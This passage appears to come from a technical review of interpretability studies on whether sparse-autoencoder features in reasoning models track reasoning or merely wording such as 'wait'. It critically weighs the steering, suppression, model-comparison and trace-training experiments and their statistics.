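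The median score rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent class. The features that respond to inserted tokens therefore also depend most on the original words, which supports the view that both tests measure reliance on wording. The trend also suggests that the context-dependent features, all of which fail Ma and colleagues' strict test, are not equally tied to wording. Labeling them all "confounds" hides that difference, which a graded score preserves.

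### Whether any feature could pass

Ma and colleagues' tests rejected all 248 features they examined, but they do not report trying the tests on a feature already known to track some content, or on an artificial one built to do so. Medical researchers do a similar check when they try a new test on patients known to have the disease, to make sure it can detect it. Without such a check, the result could mean that the candidates all track wording, or that the procedure would also reject a feature that does track content.

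Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, come closest to a positive case. They suggest that the problem Ma and colleagues criticized comes from training sparse autoencoders on single tokens, which rewards them for reproducing each word. One of their alternatives, Mean-Chunk, averages the model's activations over a span of 32 to 512 tokens, and the autoencoder then represents that average with one sparse code.

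They trained each type of autoencoder on the same billion tokens of the Pile, using activations from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B-Base. For each of five relations, including backtracking, planning and induction, they chose the feature that was active most often on that relation relative to the other relations and general Pile text. This comparison is stricter than comparing reasoning with web text alone, because several of the comparison passages also contain reasoning. They fixed the features and their detection cutoffs before testing them on rewritten passages.

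Some rewrites removed the verbal cues but kept the relation. For example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without the word "wait". Others kept the cues but removed the relation, as in "Please wait by the entrance". The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cues, while the features from two token-level autoencoders each detected fewer than 5%. Wang and colleagues also report that the Mean-Chunk features reject passages that contain only the cues.

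The token-level result supports Ma and colleagues' finding, using a different model and no search for each feature's weak points. One of the two token-level autoencoders had the best overall detection rate on the original reasoning passages, but it missed nearly all the backtracking once the cues were removed. The Mean-Chunk result suggests that a feature can still detect backtracking without the cues, so the failures in Ma and colleagues' study may be partly due to the kind of dictionary they used.

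But 66% is far from the stable response that a genuine reasoning feature should have, and the test was easier than Gemini's search, which tailored its texts to each feature. A feature for whole passages could also respond to typical subject matter, such as blocked routes and failed attempts, which remains without the word "wait". Qwen3.5-9B-Base is also a base model without the final training that produces long chains of thought, so this experiment doesn't show whether a reasoning-trained model has a similar feature, or uses one when it backtracks in its own reasoning.

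## Experiments that amplify or suppress the features

A feature can be active without the model using it, so researchers amplify or suppress the feature while the model writes and observe how the trace and the answer change. This is called steering. If amplifying a feature helps a model solve more problems, the feature may take part in the reasoning, or it may only make the model write "wait" more often, after which the model often checks its work.

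### How words can carry the effect of steering

The usual method adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation at every token:

$$x' = x + \gamma\, f_i^{\max}\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $f_i^{\max}$ is the highest strength the feature reached on a sample of text. $\gamma$ sets how much of the direction the intervention adds, and a negative value subtracts it. With $\gamma = 2$, the intervention adds twice the feature's maximum strength at every token, including those where the feature would normally be inactive. Suppression, a gentler method, scales down the feature's existing strength, so it changes nothing where the feature is inactive.

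Steering adds the same vector for every problem, so it can only change a general tendency, such as how readily the model checks a result or which words it uses to start a sentence. Anything specific to the problem, such as the fact that children pay half in the ticket problem, has to come from the rest of the model.

The model scores each possible next token $w$ by comparing its final activation with a vector $u_w$ for that token. If we ignore what later layers do and the final rescaling, steering changes the score by

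$$\Delta_w = \gamma\, f_i^{\max}\,(u_w \cdot d_i)$$

If amplifying a feature raises the score for "wait" by 2 relative to all other tokens, the odds of "wait" are multiplied by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. A 2% chance of "wait" at the start of a sentence becomes about 13%, so a trace of 100 sentences would contain about 13 "waits" instead of 2. Each "wait" becomes part of the text the model continues from, and the model often continues with a check. Some checks find errors, so accuracy rises even though the feature only made one word more likely.

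For this reason, Ma and colleagues do not treat steering as a reliable sign that a feature encodes reasoning. Two controls make the results easier to interpret. Steering with random features shows whether any intervention of similar size would have the same effect, and changing the words directly shows how much words can do without steering. A stricter test would give the steered trace to the unsteered model and let it write the answer. If the unsteered model did as well as the steered one, the whole effect would have passed through the text. The experiments described below do not include that test.

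### Small gains from amplifying selected features

Galichin and colleagues steered the distilled Llama model with features from their list of 46. They tried ten features at strengths from 1 to 8 on MATH-500 and chose a strength of $\gamma = 2$, then tested all 46 on the same benchmark. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. They then tested those nine, plus feature 3942, which made traces much shorter, on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four answer options each.

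The table converts their published percentages into numbers of problems solved and gives the average trace length on two of the benchmarks.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 (of 30) | MATH-500 (of 500) | GPQA Diamond (of 198) | Tokens, AIME | Tokens, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 466 | 99 | 12,400 | 3,900 |
| 3942 | 17 | 465 | 92 | 11,100 | 3,400 |
| 4395 | 17 | 477 | 103 | 14,700 | 4,100 |
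| 16441 | 18 | 475 | 107 | 14,000 | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 17 | 470 | 101 | 14,100 | 4,700 |
| 25953 | 18 | 471 | 105 | 12,800 | 4,200 |
| 46691 | 17 | 471 | 107 | 14,000 | 4,200 |
| 61104 | 20 | 475 | 105 | 12,000 | 3,600 |

The largest gain is on AIME, where steering feature 61104 raised the score from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems. If the two scores came from independent samples of 30 problems, their difference would have a standard error of about 12.5 points, so the gain is roughly one standard error. Both runs used the same problems, so they can also be compared problem by problem. In the most favourable case, four wrong answers became right and no right answers became wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight, well above the usual significance threshold of one in twenty. This was also the best result among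 several features, which makes a chance gain of this size more likely.

On MATH-500, steering the best feature raised the score from 93.2% to 95.4%, a gain of 11 problems. The scores differ by 1.5 standard errors if treated as independent samples. A paired test could give much stronger evidence, depending on how many problems steering fixed and how many it broke, but those counts are not reported. If steering fixed 11 problems and broke none, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If it fixed 20 and broke 9, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

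The MATH-500 gains are also biased upwards, because the researchers chose both the features and the steering strength on that benchmark and then reported scores on it. Half a percentage point is only two or three problems, so some of the nine features probably passed the first screening by luck. The other two benchmarks avoid this problem, but the largest gain on GPQA Diamond was eight questions, less than one standard error.

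Steering with six of the seven features in the table gave better scores than the unsteered model on all three benchmarks, which suggests a real effect. But these 18 comparisons share only three baseline scores, so an unlucky unsteered run on one benchmark would make every feature look better there. Galichin and colleagues say that the scores in this experiment are majority votes over four attempts, but the unsteered scores and token counts are identical to those they label as single attempts in their word-banning experiment. If the unsteered model had only one attempt, some of the gain would come from voting.

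The 2.2-point gain and the 20.5% increase in trace length reported in the abstract come from different features. Feature 4395 produced that gain, with traces about 5% longer. With feature 16778, the model produced its longest traces on MATH-500 but solved only four more problems. Feature 61104 gave the best results on AIME and shortened the traces on all three benchmarks. If the gains are real, longer reasoning therefore can't be their only cause.

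The published examples show how much steering changes the wording. When asked how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", the unsteered model spelled out the word, found the letter in three positions and answered correctly in a short paragraph. The steered model began with "Okay, so I need to figure out", wrote "Wait" six times and listed the letters repeatedly, wavering between two and three before giving the same answer. Steering added some content, because the model recounted the letters, but it also added confusion. A feature that promotes hesitant phrases could have produced both the recounting and the confusion.

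Galichin and colleagues did not repeat the benchmark tests with random features, so even a confirmed gain would not show that these 46 features work better than random ones.

### Large losses in Gemma

Ma and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with the same equation, steering with the three highest-ranked features at layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B and $\gamma = 2$.

| Benchmark | No steering | Feature 1053 amplified | Feature 0 amplified | Feature 578 amplified |
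|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract describes these changes as minimal, which is accurate for feature 578. But feature 1053 lowered the model's GPQA score by 24 points, almost six standard errors. None of the features improved a score, but two clearly affected the model.

The size of the loss does not show what the features represent. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, and the model steered with feature 1053 scored well below that. Worse reasoning alone would be unlikely to push a score below chance; more likely, the model often failed to produce a usable answer. Steering at twice a feature's maximum at every token may be too strong for this model. Ma and colleagues did not test weaker steering or random features, so the losses could come from general damage to the model.

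Forcing a feature far above its normal range could do harm even if the feature is essential to reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence for the paper's main claim that the candidate features track wording.

### A much larger gain from a feature for surprise

The most striking result comes from a feature that usually has a conversational role. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning-trained models do well because their traces simulate a discussion between several points of view. They looked for conversational features in the distilled Llama model, using a dictionary of 32,768 features that other researchers had trained on general web text. For each feature, a language model judged about 50 passages where the feature was active.

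Kim and colleagues chose feature 30939, which responds to words such as "Oh!" when people express surprise or realisation. About 66% of the passages that activated it were conversational, a higher share than for 99% of the other features. They gave the model 1,024 problems from Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

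Adding the feature's direction at a strength of 10 raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. The gain is about 13 standard errors, so sampling error cannot explain it. Subtracting the direction at the same strength lowered accuracy to 23.8%, a much smaller change.

Kim and colleagues also ran a random-feature control, which the previous two experiments lacked. They sampled 300 features that were more conversational than average and tended to be active near the start of a sentence, and another 300 that were less conversational than average. They steered the model with each feature on 16 problems, at twice that feature's maximum strength. The conversational features improved accuracy by about four points more than the others, and feature 30939 did much better than either group on average. Steering with an arbitrary feature is therefore not enough to explain the gain. The control estimates the group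 averages well, but with only 16 problems per feature, the accuracy for any single random feature has a standard error of about 11 points, which is too large to show how many individual features would match feature 30939.

Amplifying the feature that marks surprise in everyday conversation improved accuracy far more than amplifying any of the features that Galichin and colleagues had selected for reasoning, although the two experiments used different problems. Few people would say that this feature represents arithmetic, so the result weakens the case for inferring that a feature is a reasoning feature from the higher accuracy that amplifying it produces.

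Changes in the text offer a plausible explanation. The steered traces contain phrases such as "Wait, let me see" and "Another idea", and an average of almost six more checks of a result against the target. They also contain more backtracking and more use of subgoals. A model that keeps interrupting itself will try more combinations, which helps in Countdown because the model can test each one with simple arithmetic and needs only one to succeed.

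Kim and colleagues conclude that the conversational structure is not merely stylistic, because it helps the model solve problems. But a feature that tracks only style could also help, by promoting a conversational manner that leads the model to make more attempts, which can contain real calculations.

They tried to separate these routes with a statistical model relating steering, four reasoning behaviours and accuracy. They estimated that steering had a direct effect on accuracy of 0.228 and an indirect effect of 0.066 through the behaviours. The direct effect includes everything that the counts of behaviours in the text did not capture, so it could still depend on the words the reasoning model wrote. For example, steered traces might contain more attempts that the language model doing the counting missed.

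Steering adds feature 30939 to every token, but the feature is normally active on only 0.016% of tokens in general text, or about one in 6,000. The experiment therefore shows what the direction can do when it is always present, but gives little information about what the feature does when the model activates it itself.

### Changing the words directly

If wording can account for these effects, changing the words without steering any feature should also change accuracy. Galichin and colleagues' ban on ten listed words, described earlier, lowered the AIME score by ten problems, while the largest gain from steering was four. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 41.9% when the listed words were banned, but only to 48.5% when random words were banned.

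The ban also shortened the average MATH-500 trace from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, while banning random words lengthened it slightly to 4,200. This experiment did not directly alter the features, so the result shows how strongly word choice alone can affect the length and accuracy of a trace.

The opposite intervention is budget forcing, which Fang and colleagues take from Muennighoff and colleagues (2025). When the model is about to finish, the researcher appends "wait", and the model continues. Fang and colleagues applied this to answers the model had got wrong. They compared it with asking the model to reflect and answer again, and with two methods that append "wait" and then steer the continuation, one using contrastive vectors and the other using features from a sparse autoencoder. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each method corrected.

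| Model and benchmark | Ask for reflection | Append "wait" | "Wait" plus contrastive vector | "Wait" plus feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama, MATH-500 | 14% | 21% | 22% | 33% |
| Distilled Llama, AIME 2025 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Distilled Llama, GPQA | 3% | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 10% | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 4% | 7% | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 7% | 5% | 8% | 12% |

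Appending one word corrected about a fifth of the distilled Llama model's errors on MATH-500. Part of that gain may come simply from giving the model more room to continue, since the experiment didn't include a neutral word for comparison. Steering with a feature added another seven points on average across the six rows. This additional gain is larger than the reported uncertainty for the distilled Llama model on MATH-500 and for both models on GPQA.

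These gains are in correct answers, so they are better evidence of a change in content than a count of phrases would be. However, the comparison with plain budget forcing mixes the effect of steering with the effect of choosing a suitable strategy, because only the steering method used a separately trained router to choose one for each problem. The experiment also tested steering only on wrong answers, so it could not show how often steering would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

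### Steering at the last layer

Fang and colleagues argue that their features encode strategies and don't just promote keywords. To test this, they compared steering with the features to directly raising the probabilities of each strategy's keywords. Three language models judged whether the next 512 tokens showed the strategy more explicitly than an unsteered continuation. On AIME problems, steering succeeded in 76% of cases on average, and keyword boosting in 41%. For backtracking in the distilled Llama model, the figures were 69% and 30%.

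In one of their examples, the model was checking values of a number $m$ one by one, and the researchers wanted it to verify its answer by a different method. When they boosted keywords such as "another", the model wrote "let me check m=another value" and carried on as before. When they steered with a feature instead, the model proposed a new approach and compared the problem with a known formula for generating primes.

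The comparison shows that a few keywords are not enough. But the main experiments used features from the model's last layer, after which the model only rescales the activation and converts it into scores for the next token. Apart from the rescaling, steering there adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each token's score, as in the formula for $\Delta_w$.

Fang and colleagues compared two ways of changing which words the model is likely to produce. Keyword boosting makes a short list of words more likely, while the feature shifts the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. The feature can make an entire phrase more likely, such as "maybe I can think of another approach", which leads the model to a new method more reliably than the single word "another". Once the phrase is in the text, the model's ordinary computation produces the new method.

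The experiment shows that a fixed change in word preferences can redirect a model's reasoning and even correct some of its errors, but it does not show that the feature represents the strategy beyond those preferences. In Qwen3-8B, features from layers after the twentieth controlled the strategies about equally well, so intervening earlier brought no clear advantage on this measure.

The judges' instructions also favour explicit wording. A continuation that includes "Let me verify this another way" shows a strategy more explicitly than one that performs the same check without saying so. The judges agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, but that does not remove the bias if the humans answered the same question.

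### Suppressing the most active features

Suppression might seem better suited to finding out what a feature normally does, because it only reduces activity that is already there. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* used it on the three features with the highest total activation in the thinking mode of a distilled Qwen model. At each token of the trace, it replaced a feature's strength $z$ with

$$\hat z = (1-\alpha)\,z$$

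and tried four values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1, where 1 removes the feature completely. The table shows the reported changes.

| Measure | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "wait" and "let me", per 1,000 tokens | +34.17 | −19.38 | −4.33 |
| Hedges such as "might" and "possibly", per 1,000 tokens | +9.25 | −4.16 | −0.99 |
| Formulas in LaTeX code, per 1,000 tokens | −40.28 | −35.22 | −29.54 |
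| Outputs that still contain a boxed answer | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Length of the output | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Variety of words | −63% | −37% | −42% |

All of these measures concern wording, format or length, not whether the calculations were correct, so the experiment cannot show directly that the features support reasoning.

The outputs may have lost their formulas and boxed answers because the model did not finish. They became two to five and a half times as long and much more repetitive, and a model stuck in a loop may never reach the final solution, where it would normally write the boxed answer and many of its formulas. The paper takes the loss as a sign that reasoning and formal output are linked, but failing to finish is a simpler explanation and would remove the formatting whatever the features represent.

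Removing any very strong component might also cause such a breakdown. Feature 4416 had an average strength of about 74, compared with about 9 for the 20 most active features together. The paper reports no control that removes an equally strong feature with no apparent link to reasoning.

The two modes have separate dictionaries, and all three features come from the autoencoder trained on thinking text. The researchers also suppressed these features only inside the trace. To show that a feature matters specifically for thinking, they would have to suppress the same direction while the model writes an ordinary solution. If the formulas disappeared there too, the feature would be necessary for mathematical writing in general.

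In the first row, the model wrote fewer phrases such as "wait" without feature 4416, which is consistent with the feature promoting them. It wrote many more without feature 28634, so the number of such phrases is a poor measure of how much reasoning a steered model does.

### Moving features from one run to another

Researchers can copy features from a run with a chain-of-thought prompt into a run without one, instead of choosing a strength themselves. Chen, Plaat and van Stein did this in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* with two small Pythia models, which have 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Neither was trained to reason at length. The chain-of-thought prompt contained three worked examples before a school maths problem, and the other prompt contained only the problem.

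For a chosen set of features $S$, the researchers took the strengths from the run with examples and left all other strengths as they were in the plain run. They then decoded the mixture into an activation, let the model continue, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

$$\Delta \log P = \log P_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{answer})$$

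The swap raised this probability significantly in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes the internal features of sufficiently large models more causally effective.

That conclusion is limited because they took the activations from layer 2 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning steps. The difference between the runs at that point comes from the worked examples, which show both how to solve such problems and what the answers look like. The copied features might encode only that a worked solution or a number should come next. That could make the correct number more likely without any reasoning about the problem, and it might make wrong numbers more likely too. Measuring the probability of plausible wrong answers would separate these explanations.

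As in the study of thinking and no-thinking answers, each condition had its own autoencoder, so feature 100 in one dictionary may not correspond to feature 100 in the other. Swapping feature strengths by feature number makes sense only if the researchers encoded both runs with the same dictionary, and they do not specify this in their method section.

The study included random features as a control and found that the useful information was spread widely, not confined to the features that differed most between the runs. This result is equally consistent with content being distributed over many features and with a general signal about the prompt's format. It gives no reason to single out a few features as responsible for reasoning.

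### Before or after the word "wait"

Steering results also depend on when a feature is normally active. A model chooses each token using the activation at the token before it. In "Five tickets at 12 euros make 60. Wait, the children pay half", it chooses "Wait" while processing the full stop after 60. A feature active at the full stop could contribute to this choice, but one that first becomes active at "Wait" can influence only what follows.

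Timing alone cannot show whether a feature detects errors or only tracks the word "wait". A feature that detects errors would probably be active before the word, and one that detects the word would probably be active on reading it. But the activation at the preceding full stop also has to carry information about the next token, so an early feature may represent only that "wait" is likely to come next. Researchers could test this by comparing places where the model gives "wait" the same probability, some after a real error and some after a correct step. If the feature is stronger after the errors, it carries more than a prediction of the word.

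Late activation is also ambiguous. A model that often starts sentences with "wait" may write the word before it detects the error, since each new token gives it another round of computation. A feature that tracks the error would then activate at or after "wait". The useful comparison is between uses of "wait" that introduce a correction and uses that do not.

ReasonScore averages over a window on both sides of each listed word, so it can't distinguish a feature that leads to the word from one that responds to it. Ma and colleagues' token injection tests only how features respond to words already in the text. Steering tests whether features affect the words the model writes.

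*Thinking vs. NoThinking* cites earlier work that distinguishes input features, which detect patterns, from output features, which influence what a model writes. A feature can be one without being the other, and the earlier work found that steering works best with output features. A comparison by Fang and colleagues is consistent with this. They selected one group of features by effect on next-token scores and an equally large group by ReasonScore. In the distilled Llama model, 61% of the first group could control a reasoning strategy, compared with 33% of the second. Many features active around words such as "wait" therefore have little power to produce the corresponding strategy, possibly because they mainly respond to words already written.

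Researchers could test the two roles separately by changing when they amplify a feature. Amplifying it only at the ends of sentences would show whether it makes the model write "wait". To test whether it makes a real correction more likely, they could insert "Wait" themselves and amplify the feature only afterwards, so that the word is present both with and without amplification.

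## Comparisons of models and of training data

Some researchers have compared models before and after reasoning training. A feature that only detects words such as "wait" and "perhaps" shouldn't need reasoning training to form, because those words are already common in an ordinary language model's training data. A feature that appears only after reasoning training therefore counts against the simplest stylistic explanation. Other researchers have altered the traces that student models learn from, by corrupting the content or removing the cue words, and measured how well the students then solve problems.

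### Looking for the 46 features in the original model

Galichin and colleagues studied when the 46 features they had labelled emerge. They combined two models, the original Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, with two kinds of text, general text from the SlimPajama collection and DeepSeek-R1's traces. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model processing general text, then continued training it in two steps, switching the text in one and the model in the other. They did this in both orders. Each step used 30% as many tokens as training from scratch.

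They counted a feature as present in a dictionary if any direction in that dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so a threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features found |
|---|---|---|
| Original | General | 0% |
| Distilled | General | 0% |
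| Original | R1's traces | 4% |
| Distilled (text switched first) | R1's traces | 60% |
| Distilled (model switched first) | R1's traces | 51% |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that the features emerge only after reasoning training, and that neither the traces nor the distilled model is enough alone.

The result for the original model reading R1's traces is the hardest to explain if the features only detect words. The model read every "wait" and "perhaps" in the traces, but the dictionary contained only about two of the 46 features. The amount of training on traces does not explain this, because the route that switched the model first also used traces in only one step and ended with about half the features. Something about the distilled model's activations therefore matters.

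Distillation could have changed a feature's direction without changing its function. It alters the model's weights, so the direction that represents "wait" may rotate and still respond to the same word. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within 0.06 of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 would be strong evidence that two features are related. The rule would still count the feature as absent. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss rotated features. Comparing the tokens on which features are active would be a better test, because a rotated word detector would still be active on the same words.

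Rotation cannot explain the 0% for the distilled model on general text, since the features came from that model. The likely cause is the text, which contains few passages like those R1 writes. An autoencoder trained on it would be unlikely to learn separate directions for such passages, whether those directions tracked the reasoning or the phrasing.

The comparison also favours the last two rows of the table, because only they come close to repeating the conditions under which the reference dictionary was trained. Galichin and colleagues trained that dictionary, the source of the 46 features, on the distilled model, with half the tokens taken from R1's traces. Even so, at least 40% of the 46 were missing, which the researchers attribute to continuing the training of an old autoencoder instead of starting a new one. Of the 200 features on the shortlist, up to 78% appeared at the end. A third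 group, drawn at random from the reference dictionary, would show whether features with no link to reasoning follow the same pattern.

Even truly new features could be stylistic, because distillation teaches style. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found, using token counts on AIME 2024 problems, that a distilled model's use of human-sounding words and logical connectors closely resembled R1's. A model that has learned to write "Wait" in the middle of a solution needs some internal signal for when to write it, which the original model may lack because it rarely writes that way. The four-stage comparison makes it less likely that the 46 features are word detectors inherited unchanged from the original model, but it does not rule out features for producing R1's phrasing, which would also appear only after distillation.

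### A direction that both models share

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared the same two models without an autoencoder. They had GPT-4o mark the places where the distilled model backtracked in 300 of its traces, and ran both models over the traces. For each model, they averaged the layer 10 activations shortly before the backtracking and subtracted the average over comparable positions in all the traces:

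$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar{x}_{\text{all}}$$

The most effective vectors came from about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking, usually at the start of the preceding sentence. In "Five tickets at 12 euros make 60. Wait, the children pay half", those tokens are roughly "Five tickets at". The vector therefore can't be a response to "Wait" or, in a sentence this short, to the wrong total, because the model hasn't written either yet.

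Adding the original model's vector to the distilled model made it backtrack about as much as adding the distilled model's own vector. Neither vector made the original model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Ward and colleagues infer that distillation repurposed a representation the original model already had.

This bears on the rotation problem because the two models' versions of what seems to be one direction differ by about 42 degrees, only just close enough to count as the same direction under Galichin and colleagues' rule. A slightly larger angle would have made the direction count as absent from the original model. The two studies examined different layers (10 and 19) and different kinds of direction, so their results don't contradict each other. But they show how much a claim that a feature is new can depend on the threshold.

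Ward and colleagues also tested whether their vector simply promotes the word, by calculating how much it would raise the scores of "wait" and "but" if later layers did nothing. The original model's layer 10 vector had no significant positive effect on these scores. Vectors from later layers did raise them but were less effective for steering. The layer 10 vector must therefore work through further computation. Compared with the last-layer steering described earlier, this is better evidence for something more abstract than a keyword.

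It is harder to say how abstract the direction is, because the researchers measured backtracking in the steered text as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". They checked this measure against human and GPT-4o judgements and found it acceptable, but it can't distinguish a real correction from an idle "wait". Adding random noise also raised the share noticeably, though much less than adding the vector did. In unsteered traces, the direction was active across much of the text, including places where no backtracking followed, and was sometimes inactive where the model did backtrack. This makes it a poor detector of both errors and the word "wait". The researchers suggest that it is one of several signals that jointly trigger backtracking.

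Another comparison suggests that distillation creates new directions. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark trained a crosscoder, an autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several models, on Qwen models and their fine-tuned versions. They report that the distilled models' directions for self-reflection, deduction and other kinds of reasoning differ significantly from those of the base models. As with the 46 features, a different direction may still serve the same function.

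### Steering an original model towards reasoning

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) proposed and tested the idea that a base model can already carry out steps such as checking and backtracking, and that reasoning training mainly teaches it when to use them. If so, a base model should reason well once something else controls when it uses them.

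They built that arrangement in three steps:

1. They averaged a reasoning-trained model's activations over each of 430,122 sentences from its traces, and used a very small autoencoder, with between 5 and 50 features, to sort the sentences into categories.
2. For each category, they searched for a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write what the reasoning-trained model had written. They also trained one general vector on randomly chosen traces, to capture what traces have in common, such as the first person.
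3. The base model then wrote the solution while the reasoning-trained model read along. The category that was most active in the reasoning-trained model determined which vector to add. The researchers tried several strengths and kept the token that the reasoning-trained model found most likely.

The table gives the results on MATH-500. The last column is the share of the gap between the two models that steering closed.

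| Base model | Reasoning-trained model | Base | Steered | Reasoning-trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled Llama 8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled Qwen 14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled Qwen 32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
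| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The best result, with the reinforcement-learning model QwQ-32B, required steering only 12% of the tokens. The Llama pair, which Galichin and colleagues studied, gained almost nothing here, although steering closed 56% of its gap on the easier GSM8K problems.

The MATH-500 result for the distilled Llama model is therefore consistent with the claim that its reasoning features are new, but supports that claim only weakly. Steering could also have failed because the vectors were poor, which Venhoff and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the low gains in smaller models, or because the original 8B model makes too many errors whatever strategy it follows.

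The QwQ experiment is more informative about style, because Venhoff and colleagues repeated it with parts removed. The general vector alone raised the base model's score from 63.4% to 76.8%, which is 13.4 points of the full method's 21-point gain. Replacing the category vectors with random ones gave 77.2%, and choosing the category at random gave 77.8%. Almost two thirds of the gain therefore came from a vector for whatever traces have in common, including their style. Using the right category at the right moment added about seven points, or roughly three standard errors on 500 problems.

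Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors are too few to specify the answers to hundreds of problems, so steering must activate abilities that the base model already has. That argument is sound, but a vector that makes the base model open a sentence with "Let me check" would activate those abilities too, and the search in step 2 rewarded matching the reasoning-trained model's exact words. The reasoning-trained model also helped to choose the steered tokens in step 3, so it may have supplied more than the timing.

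### Training on traces with altered content or wording

The other experiments changed the traces used to train a model and measured its performance. They show how much of the benefit of a trace depends on its content and how much on its form, but they can't show what any feature tracks because none of them examined features.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on long traces that they had altered in several ways. Using incorrect samples or removing the reasoning keywords made little difference to performance, but the structure of the trace was critical. They summarise this as "structure, not content", but structure in their sense differs from style as this report uses the term. If the model tries one method in a trace, finds that it fails and tries another, that series of operations is partly content, even if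 the numbers are wrong.

Cue words may be replaceable in principle and still be important to a particular trained model. This would explain why the keyword result seems to conflict with the word ban that Galichin and colleagues imposed, under which the distilled Llama model's scores fell sharply. A student that never sees "wait" in training can learn to begin a check in some other way, but one that has learned to begin its checks with "wait" loses its usual opening when researchers forbid the word after training.

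In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) tried to reproduce the style of reasoning traces without using R1. They analysed 17,000 successful traces and identified four kinds of phrase that mark a change of stage: realisation ("Wait"), verification ("Let me check"), exploration ("What if") and integration ("Now I see how"). They then instructed GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training like R1's, to write solutions with these phrases and stages. They compared about 18,000 of these scripted traces, all with correct answers, with the same number from R1. They also made a version of the scripted traces that led to wrong answers, and a set of questions and answers without traces. The table shows MATH-500 scores after training on each dataset.

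| Training text | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Answers without traces | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |
| Scripted traces, wrong answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| Scripted traces, correct answers | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| R1's traces | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |

The scripted traces gave around nine tenths of the gain from R1's traces for the two smaller models, but just over half for Qwen. On AIME 2024, Qwen trained on the scripted traces solved 14 of 30 problems, while GPT-4o, which wrote those traces, solved only 5 with the same instructions. Qwen is unlikely to have learned that skill from GPT-4o, so the training probably drew out an ability Qwen already had, much as Venhoff and colleagues propose.

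It is less clear whether the scripted phrases did this. The scripted traces also contain correct worked solutions, and the set without traces removes both the reasoning and the phrases. The comparison lacks a set of plain GPT-4o solutions with the same reasoning but no "Wait" or "What if". The usual contrast between traces and web text lacks the same control. Lippmann and Yang also count trace length and the frequency of backtracking as style, and these can change the reasoning itself.

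The traces with wrong answers do not settle the question either. They still improved every model, but only 40% to 50% as much as the correct scripted traces did, so correctness mattered a good deal. Lippmann and Yang also point out that the reasoning in each trace is correct up to the answer, so they do not claim that style alone improves reasoning.

### Traces that belong to another problem

Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, removed the content much more thoroughly, in a setting where a program could check every step. They trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

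$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and $h$ estimates the steps remaining by adding the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. With the start at (0, 0) and the goal at (3, 2), for example, the trace might contain "create 1 0 c1 c4", which records that the search has reached cell (1, 0) after one step and that at least four remain.

Models trained on correct traces performed much better than models trained on solutions alone, but many of their correct paths followed invalid traces. The researchers then trained models on traces unrelated to the mazes they accompanied. Performance stayed largely the same and in some cases improved, including on kinds of maze absent from the training data.

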